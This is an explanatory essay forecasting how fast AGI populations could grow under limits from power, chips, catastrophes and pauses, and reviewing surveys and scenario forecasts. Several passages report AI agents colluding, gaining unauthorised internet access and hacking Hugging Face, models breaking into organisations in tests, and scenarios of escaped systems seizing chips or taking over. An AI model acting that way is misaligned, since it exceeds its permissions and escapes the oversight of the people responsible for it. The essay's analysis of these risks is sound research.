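At one watt each, a trillion systems would use less than a third of today's electricity supply. The first doubling of that supply would add more than three times what the systems needed, so AI would not have to take power from homes and factories, which people would object to.

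Cutting power use from 100 watts to one requires a 100-fold gain in efficiency, which could come from both software and chips. If computing power per watt kept rising by about a third a year, as it recently did at OpenAI, chips alone would take 16 years to deliver that gain. If chip research went four times as fast, they would take four years. If software became ten times as efficient, chips would need only a tenfold gain, which would take eight years at the recent pace or two at the faster one. In the fast case described earlier, efficiency improves enough that a trillion systems would draw about 190 GW.

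Growth from ten million AGI systems to a billion could be sudden, because a billion systems at 100 watts each would use less than 3 percent of the world's electricity. If software became a hundred times more efficient, the new systems would run on the chips and power already in use. Without better software, a billion systems would need about 100 million H100 equivalents, five times as many as existed in March 2026. Chip supply would take nearly two years to grow that much at its recent pace.

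Electricity would start to limit growth between one billion and ten billion systems. At 100 watts each, ten billion systems would use more than a quarter of the world's current electricity output, and the grid would probably need years to expand. Another tenfold gain in software efficiency could still make this stage sudden.

The last hundredfold increase, from ten billion to a trillion, is the hardest to complete within months. At 100 watts per system, it would take 100 billion H100 equivalents as well as the new power plants. Growth at this stage would look gradual at first, while industry built the machines that make other machines. The population could then double every year or even every few months. Growth could be sudden from the start only if each system already ran on around a watt or less, or if companies had built far more chips and power plants for other AI systems than AGI needed.

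## How a global catastrophe or a deliberate halt would change the path

A war that destroyed the world's chip factories before anyone built AGI would delay the first systems and leave fewer chips to run them on. If the war came a few years later, when AGI systems already existed, their number would eventually shrink as their chips wore out, unless robots could by then make new chips. During a deliberate halt, the number of AGI systems might stay at zero, stop growing, or keep doubling, depending on what the halt covered.

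### A catastrophe before the first AGI

Taiwan makes about nine tenths of the world's most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and China's Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore stop most of the supply of advanced chips while leaving existing data centres undamaged.

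If a war stopped chip production for five years, when the supply would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, the world would end up with about a hundredth of the chips it would have had. If someone developed AGI at that point, the first population of AGI systems would also be about a hundredth as large. AGI would probably arrive later too, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

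The software would be much easier to preserve. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a company can keep copies in several countries.

Chipmaking skills are easier to lose than written knowledge. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. A severe pandemic could have a milder effect of this kind by killing or scattering staff while leaving factories intact. Even in normal times, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people limits how fast chip manufacturing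 can expand.

A nuclear war could also destroy power stations, ports and chemical plants. The chip industry would then have to wait for much of the economy to recover.

Even a setback of a century would not necessarily be permanent. The philosopher Will MacAskill argues in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that the survivors of a very severe collapse would probably rebuild industry, since they would still have crops, tools and libraries. One of his main worries about recovery is that people have already burned much of the most accessible coal. If he is right that recovery is likely, most catastrophes would delay the start of growth in the number of AGI systems but not slow the growth. In the slow case described earlier, going from ten million systems to a billion takes 6.6 years whether it starts in 2035 or 2135. Growth might even be faster after a collapse, because the survivors would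 already know how to build a language model.

A catastrophe would prevent a large population permanently only if humanity died out, never regained advanced industry, or decided against building AGI.

### While AI still depends on people

At first, AGI systems will depend on people to run power stations, replace broken parts and make chips. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

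If a catastrophe stopped chip production but spared the data centres and the power grid, the number of AGI systems could decline quite slowly. If a fraction *f* of the remaining chips fails each year without being replaced, and the software stays the same, a population of *N*₀ systems falls to *N*₀ × (1 − *f*)^*t* after *t* years.

Large cloud companies usually spread the cost of a server over about five or six years in their accounts. Chips can last longer than that, and owners who couldn't buy new ones would presumably run the old ones until they broke. The failure rates in this table are assumptions, and real rates would probably rise as the chips aged. Each row starts from a billion systems.

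| Chips that fail each year | Systems after 5 years | Systems after 10 years | Time to fall to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 770 million | 600 million | 135 years |
| 10 percent | 590 million | 350 million | 66 years |
| 20 percent | 330 million | 110 million | 31 years |

Better software could more than make up for these losses. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, running efficiency would have to improve by only 11 percent a year to keep the number of systems constant. If efficiency kept tripling each year, as in the fast case, the population would grow 2.7-fold a year. It would shrink only if efficiency gains fell below 11 percent a year, which might happen early if the catastrophe also disrupted research.

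Losing electricity would be a more urgent problem than worn-out chips. If the people who run the grid died or fled, most data centres would shut down once their backup generators ran out of fuel. A billion systems could stop running within weeks, far faster than their number had grown. But the models would still be in storage, so owners could restart the systems as soon as the power came back.

### Once machines maintain their own industry

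Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and supporting industry that could keep making more copies indefinitely if every human suddenly died. These systems would have to repair power stations and data centres, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and print chips on it. They would also need new sources of materials when old ones ran out, and protection against rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

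In January 2026, Cotra wrote that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never exist.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra points out that companies already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she thinks these robots lack capable minds more than capable bodies. Lee doubts that any existing robot has hands as good as a person's, or could work for years without expensive repairs. He says Starship's delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot that can do what a person can, he expects that producing 100 million to a billion affordable ones will take 10 to 20 years.

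Cotra and Lee also disagree about unwritten knowledge in chip factories. Cotra expects that companies will train AI systems on it, because more chip production would be very profitable, or that the systems will learn it by trial and error. Lee suspects that most routine factory work is already automated and that the remaining expertise is the hard part to automate.

Lee's examples show that working prototypes can take a long time to spread, but his delivery robots had to earn a profit in a business with thin margins. Chip factories would have much more money to spend on automation. Cotra's forecast, however, requires mines, power stations, chip factories and robot factories all to run without people, so a delay in any one would postpone self-sufficiency. Ten years therefore seems early, though fifty seems late if AGI arrives soon and helps design the robots.

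If AGI appeared in 2030, there would be a period during which the loss of humanity could also end the AI population. That period would last only about six years on Cotra's median forecast, and more than forty on Lee's.

The AI population could become hard to destroy well before it was fully self-sufficient. Cotra would like researchers to track how many people AI depends on, because needing a million people, 10,000 or 1,000 would have very different consequences. If AI needed only a few thousand people, it might survive a pandemic that killed half of humanity. Lee expects the number to stay high, because robots may do 99 percent of a job but still need someone nearby for the rest, for example at a mine in Chile or in a crawl space full of cables. He accepts that an AI system could direct people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, but he thinks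 such a society would need tens of millions of people.

### A catastrophe caused by AI

AI Impacts argues that an AI system would destroy what keeps it running if it killed the people who run the grid and make chips. To be confident that it could replace them, the AI system would first have to test whether it could run its entire supply chain. This gives it a practical reason to avoid killing everyone early, but it's less reassuring about a loss of control, since AI systems might be able to take over while people still did the physical work.

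AI systems outside human control could multiply without customer demand or human permission. In the earlier example, half of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents run models, and a tenth of that half runs ten million AGI systems. If escaped systems took over every chip, their number could reach 200 million without any new hardware.

Chan and colleagues warn that escaped systems could form networks that are hard to contain. They describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, gained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that large numbers of copies can work together against their instructions, but much weaker evidence that they could keep themselves running for months on stolen chips.

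A disaster that people survived could instead lead to a ban. By the end of that July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, comparing an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. A disaster that killed many people would probably create much stronger support for a halt.

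### Limits on training, chips and use

A ban on training AGI would keep the number of systems at zero if it began early enough and nobody evaded it. If the ban came after the first AGI was trained, its owners could keep copying it.

| What the limit covers | While it lasts | If it ends suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Training, before the first AGI | No AGI systems, but chips accumulate | Many copies run as soon as someone trains an AGI |
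| Training, after the first AGI | Copies of existing models multiply | Better models can replace them |
| Making chips | Numbers grow only through better software | Growth resumes as factories restart |
| Running models | Few copies run, but chips and models may improve | Owners can start copies immediately |

*We're not ready* considers an American ban on training runs larger than the biggest so far, with no limits on chip production or efficiency improvements, and concludes that the ban would probably be good. But if an AGI already existed, this ban would leave in place almost everything that increases the number of copies.

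Some proposed limits would increase the number of AI copies running. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to run models for outside customers, or 100 percent during a temporary pause. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44 percent of its chips to run models in 2025. Raising that share to 70 percent would allow about 1.6 times as many copies, and raising it to 100 percent about 2.3 times as many. AI Futures Project acknowledges that human researchers could also keep finding cheaper ways to run the models.

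The same proposal would require companies to spend perhaps 25 percent of their compute on safety research and publish the results. An alternative would let them use an AI model for research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule could lengthen each cycle of the software feedback loop. In Solomonoff's example of ever-shorter doublings, if each doubling took at least nine months, growth from ten million systems to a billion would take about six and a half years instead of about four.

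AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit risk directly, with independent assessors estimating the danger from each company. Its illustrative limit is a 1 percent chance per month of AI irreversibly taking over. Such a limit would let companies advance when they had good evidence of safety, but it would depend heavily on the assessors' judgement. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse badly designed limits by slowing every company except a favoured one.

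### What accumulates during a pause

Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million copies of an AGI, but a government bans it from training one for three years. If its number of chips doubles each year, it could run eight million copies once the ban ends and training finishes. Without the ban, it could have run one million copies at the start, then two, four and eight million as the three years passed. The ban leads to the same final number, but through a single jump from zero to eight million instead of three years of gradual growth.

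Better software would make the jump larger. If running efficiency also tripled each year during the ban, the company could run 216 million copies. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* makes a similar calculation for training runs. They suppose that three years of better chips would multiply the compute a company could afford by 64, better software by another 64, and higher spending by 8. The first run after the pause would then be effectively about 32,000 times as large. The chip estimate assumes a new generation every year that is four times as good as the last, which is faster than the recent growth in the world's total supply.

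*Against argument from overhang risk* replies that a pause would reduce investment in chips, research and infrastructure, and that fewer people would enter the field. If chip growth fell from 100 percent a year to 25 percent, the company would have about twice as many chips after three years instead of eight times as many. The AGI population would then stay smaller than it would have been without the pause, unless growth later sped up.

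AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models of progress after a pause. In one, a company quickly catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a three-year pause delays progress by three years. AI Impacts expects a result between the two, partly because companies learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better for a company that completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* gives some historical reason to doubt a full catch-up. It finds that overhangs are uncommon, with land speed records a partial exception that did not last.

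Other commenters on the overhang essay object that people would keep buying chips to run existing models, and that existing commitments would sustain investment for several years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the second point some support, because further growth now depends on large data centres and factories that companies must plan well in advance. Many of those projects would probably continue after a pause began.

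The reply about investment seems to apply more strongly to the ability of AI systems than to the number of copies. A company that stopped training large models would lose practice at it, but running more copies of a finished model requires little besides chips. If a ban covered only training, companies would still have good reason to buy chips, because existing models would still earn money. A ban on both training and use would reduce demand for chips much more.

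A pause also has to end suddenly to cause a jump. AI Impacts notes that an overhang doesn't matter under a stable limit that nobody can evade. Governments could raise a limit gradually, which would spread the catch-up over several years.

### A slowdown with billions of systems

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan, called Plan A, for the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, the two governments take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They raise a shared limit on AI's abilities until it matches top human experts, then pause to work on making it safe. They don't limit the number of systems, so millions to billions of them work during the slowdown.

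Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the growing stock of chips would make any breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each AGI used a constant amount of compute, a stock that could run ten million systems in 2030 would grow enough to run a billion in 2033 and 100 billion in 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's compute could take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

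A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replies that experiments would still take time, which makes an intelligence explosion in a single day very hard to believe. But the large number of chips would still be there, so if the halt broke down, the number of AGI systems could increase sharply even if their ability rose more slowly.

Plan A tries to discourage cheating by letting each country destroy the other's computing power. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. The attacking country would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that the cheating country could use to rebuild its data centres, along with most of the physical economy. This would greatly reduce the number of AGI systems, but it would also impoverish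 the attacking country's own people.

Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could later allow more chips if that proved safer, but they would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy existing ones. This approach would limit the eventual number of systems more than their early growth. If software efficiency tripled every year, ten million systems could still become a billion in about four years, but they probably wouldn't reach a trillion.

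### How long a halt could last

The pauses of 2026 were narrow and mostly brief. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks after its models broke into real organisations during tests. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. These pauses were meant to give the companies time to improve their safeguards, and did not limit the supply of chips.

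One country probably could not halt alone for long. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. A halt under an international agreement might last years or decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes building up in stages to an agreement that would postpone superintelligence until people could develop it safely.

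An agreement to halt AI development would be hard to reach because investors in AI infrastructure would lose heavily from a long halt. Axios calls its construction the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Agreements can also fail after governments sign them. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026.

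Some chips would also escape any agreement. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Based on the world's supply in March 2026, the remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 H100 equivalents, enough to run three million AGI systems if each used a tenth of a chip. These hidden chips would matter most if the halt began after an AGI existed and someone had kept or stolen a copy to run on them. The AI Futures Project expects that a hidden project without such a copy would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

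## What surveys and scenario forecasts expect

Most AGI forecasts give an arrival date but little information about how many systems would follow. The most relevant survey covers digital minds, which are computer systems capable of subjective experience. In its median forecasts, the collective welfare capacity of digital minds would equal that of a billion people five years after the first one appeared, and a trillion people after ten.

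### Five years to a billion

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Eighteen studied digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics, and seven were professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and appear by 2040, even if they thought this unlikely. They then estimated how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of people.

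| Welfare capacity to match | Median, in years after the first digital mind | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 497.6 |

An answer of "never" was counted as 10,000 years in calculating the medians. The means are much higher than the medians because a few respondents expected growth to take hundreds or thousands of years.

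The medians imply tenfold growth each year between a million and a billion, then fourfold growth each year between a billion and a trillion. In the fast case described earlier, where chips and efficiency keep improving at recent rates, capacity grows 7.5-fold a year and each thousandfold increase takes about 3.4 years. The median forecasts therefore don't require an intelligence explosion. The growth they imply also slows as the population grows, whereas a software feedback loop would speed it up. The comparison is rough, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

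The first two years look slow by comparison. A company with OpenAI's 2025 chips could probably run a million AGI systems as soon as it had one. Respondents' comments suggest that growth could be delayed if a developer used the first digital minds only internally while it monitored them, or if a government limited how quickly companies could make more.

Respondents' reasons for expecting fast growth included a compute overhang and the ease of copying software. Other reasons didn't depend on customer demand. Digital minds might want to replicate, and some people might create large numbers of happy digital minds for moral reasons.

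According to one comment, a trillion digital minds would need 10²⁷ FLOP per second if each used as much compute as a human brain, estimated at 10¹⁵. That is about 50,000 times what the world's AI chips could perform in March 2026. The comment argues that this much effective compute might exist when the first digital mind appears, because training compute was growing 4.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold. At that combined rate, a 50,000-fold increase would take about four years. But the total supply of chips has grown more slowly than training compute. With chips growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency still growing threefold, the increase would take nearly five and a half years.

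On the other hand, there may be little demand for software that can feel. If people wanted digital minds mainly in robots, the supply of robots would limit the number of minds. Money and electricity could run short, and people might refuse to create a population whose moral weight exceeded their own. In their comments, some respondents also discounted the largest numbers simply because they sounded crazy.

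One scenario in the comments begins with people creating a million digital minds within five years, without thinking much about it, and then branches three ways. If people realise what they have done and stop, reaching a billion takes hundreds of years. If the minds have a drive to reproduce, it takes only a couple more years. If a catastrophe destroys the infrastructure, the population collapses. A median across such different futures may not describe any of them.

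The assumption that the first digital mind would appear in 2040 probably led respondents to forecast faster growth in the number of digital minds. The median respondent gave only a 40 percent chance that one would exist by then. If one appeared that early, digital minds would presumably be easy to create, or a side effect of ordinary AI progress, and many more would soon follow. The same people might expect slower growth if the first one arrived in 2080.

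Caviola and Saad recruited respondents through digital minds research groups, academic networks and AI policy organisations, and warn that they probably reached too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50 percent among digital minds researchers and 15 percent among the seven professional forecasters. Seven people are too few to establish much, but the gap suggests that a different mix of respondents could have produced different results.

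### Why welfare capacity is not a count of AGI systems

Caviola and Saad define welfare capacity as the capacity to benefit or be harmed in a way that matters morally in itself. Under their definition of a digital mind, an AGI without subjective experience would have none, so a trillion such systems would add nothing to total welfare capacity. This could easily happen, since the median respondent gave only a 70 percent chance that machine-learning systems could have experiences even in principle.

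One digital mind could also count for many people. A thousand minds, each with a million times the welfare capacity of a human, would match a billion humans. Most respondents doubted that minds with more than a thousand times human capacity would contribute much within ten years, but a few thought they might. It is also unclear where one mind ends and another begins. One respondent imagined all the data centres running Anthropic's Claude having a single experience, in which case millions of instances would be one mind. A copy that thinks fifty times as fast as a person may have fifty times the welfare capacity if welfare depends on experienced time, or no more than the person if it depends on clock time.

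The two populations would probably start growing at different times too. The median respondent gave a 27.5 percent chance that digital minds would come before AGI. If AGI came first, millions or billions of AGI systems might already be running when the first digital mind appeared. An update that made existing systems conscious could then create a billion digital minds without adding any AGI systems. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how quickly AGI systems would multiply, although limits on chips, electricity and demand would apply to both populations.

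### What AI researchers say in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Company researchers mostly saw steady improvements to current methods as a clear path to AI that can do AI research. Academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student argued that current language models can't produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. But both groups had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected change to be much more gradual than talk of an explosion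 suggests.

Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the premise that AI could improve itself recursively. Many more doubted that the result would be explosive, and Field and colleagues found technical reasons for doubt in 16 interviews. Eleven people mentioned limited compute and five mentioned data.

Each group has reasons to distrust the other. Company researchers said they had seen many confident predictions of failure turn out wrong. Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI, and one said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked looking like a crackpot. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join AI companies, and those companies have to impress investors. The divide is therefore weak evidence of who is right. It may also have changed since 2025, because the interviews took place before METR found that AI had helped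 speed up Anthropic's progress.

Many of the researchers expected companies to keep their strongest research systems for internal use. The count is 17 of 25 in the paper's abstract, but half of the 20 people with a clear answer in its results section. Another 20 percent expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

The most common reason given for secrecy was that a release would help competitors. The second most common was limited compute. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by renting those chips to customers. The main argument for release was that companies need revenue to satisfy investors.

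If companies kept these systems internal, the number of copies could grow only as fast as their own supply of chips. The public might still get very large numbers of weaker systems. One PhD student expected companies to keep their largest models to themselves and sell smaller ones that were cheaper to run and trained to imitate them. Whether these smaller models counted as AGIs would depend on how much ability they lost.

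These proportions are not reliable estimates for the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. They also used Claude to classify participants' positions on some questions. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

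The AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of its supporting papers, starts from a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. Its median forecast is that superintelligence follows about a year later, with wide margins of error. The forecast assumes no increase in training compute, so the gains would have to come mainly from better software.

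*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* defines a superhuman coder partly by how many copies a company can run. Using 5 percent of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as an engineer. A company with 1,000 research engineers could therefore run 30,000 agents that do as much coding as 900,000 engineers.

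AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimates that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people working around the clock. Using all its compute, the company could run about 17 million copies, and slowing them to human speed might raise that to about 830 million. Even in this very fast scenario, one company would have fewer than a billion systems, because so much of the gain goes into speed and ability.

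The forecasters expected these events somewhat later than the scenario shows. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, but 2027 was still his most likely year. The three overall forecasts for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033, and two of their ranges extended past 2050. The chart for the same milestone in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) also assumes no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or major supply chain disruption.

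The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted that coding would be fully automated about three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The group's forecasts then moved slightly earlier. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) estimates that real progress has been about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027.

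The update's preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers, assuming that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that engineers now work twice as fast with AI, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that coding is fully automated when engineers work 20 times as fast. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which would take a little over four doublings, or 21 months, until around spring 2028.

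But the present speed-up is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study. If that were correct and the doubling time were still five months, full automation would take almost nine doublings and arrive around spring 2030. That is only two years later, even though AI's measured help today would be 25 times smaller, because exponential growth soon makes up the difference. The doubling time matters more, and Kokotajlo's estimate of it relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

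The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and considers the scenario's account of early 2026, which centred on automated coding, very accurate. The account of mid-2026 was much less accurate, because China did not combine its AI projects as predicted. The largest error was in predicting public attention to AI. These results support the scenario's general pace, but they can't test its claim that superintelligence follows a superhuman coder within about a year.

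The update also made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower, because the model now includes the time needed to train a new system before anyone can benefit from better software. Eli Lifland still expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and production. His colleague Brendan Halstead sets a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays.

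All three forecasters assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the pauses of 2026 don't count against their forecasts. A prediction of what will actually happen also has to include the chance of longer pauses.

### A slower panel and the limits of each method

Sarma and colleagues report that in November 2025 the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. AI 2027 predicts a far larger effect more than a decade earlier. The panel's experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave AI about an 81 percent chance or more of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less.

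The panel forecast AI's effect on society, which is hard to convert into a number of systems. A technology of the century might involve a billion AGIs, or a much larger number of narrower systems and no AGI.

Sarma and colleagues compare the main forecasting methods. Language models drafted most of their review, and human researchers directed and checked it. Surveys can show what specialists believe and how their beliefs change, but nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. The answers can also change quickly. In 2022 the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later the median in a similar survey was 2047.

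Forecasting platforms react faster than surveys and have done well on short-term questions. On Metaculus, one such platform, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This is earlier than the surveys' dates partly because Metaculus uses an easier definition of AGI. A good record on questions that resolve within a year doesn't guarantee accuracy about something that has never happened.

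Compute-based models have explicit assumptions, so critics can change one and see how the forecast changes. The forecasts are very sensitive to these changes. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a median of about 2050, while analyses that put newer data into such models give dates around 2030. Trend extrapolation relies more on measured data, but it can't predict when a trend will break. People can check the details of a scenario such as AI 2027 as time passes, though a detailed story can seem more likely than it is.

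### The date of AGI and the speed afterwards

In Field and colleagues' interviews, company and academic researchers disagree mostly about when AI could take over AI research. It could happen soon if current methods are enough, but if they aren't, someone has to discover better ones first. The AI Futures Project has also revised its dates more than its account of what follows. By contrast, Caviola and Saad's question about growth sets a latest date for the first digital mind, so the answers differ mostly in how fast growth is afterwards. AI 2027 and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel differ on both the date and the speed afterwards, as well as on how quickly people would put new abilities to use.

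Sarma and colleagues describe another view on speed, that a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates research and superintelligence. People with this view could still expect billions of AGI systems during that decade, since ordinary growth in chips and efficiency might be enough to support them. Even someone who expects superintelligence within a year might expect few systems at first, if one company kept them all.

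A later arrival date for AGI, like a long pause, could make the increase in numbers more sudden. Suppose the world could run ten million AGI systems on the chips it has in 2030, but nobody knows how to build one until 2047, the median forecast in the survey of AI researchers. If the supply of chips grew by 50 percent a year, it would be about a thousand times larger by then. If each system still needed the same amount of compute, the world could run ten billion almost as soon as the first one existed.
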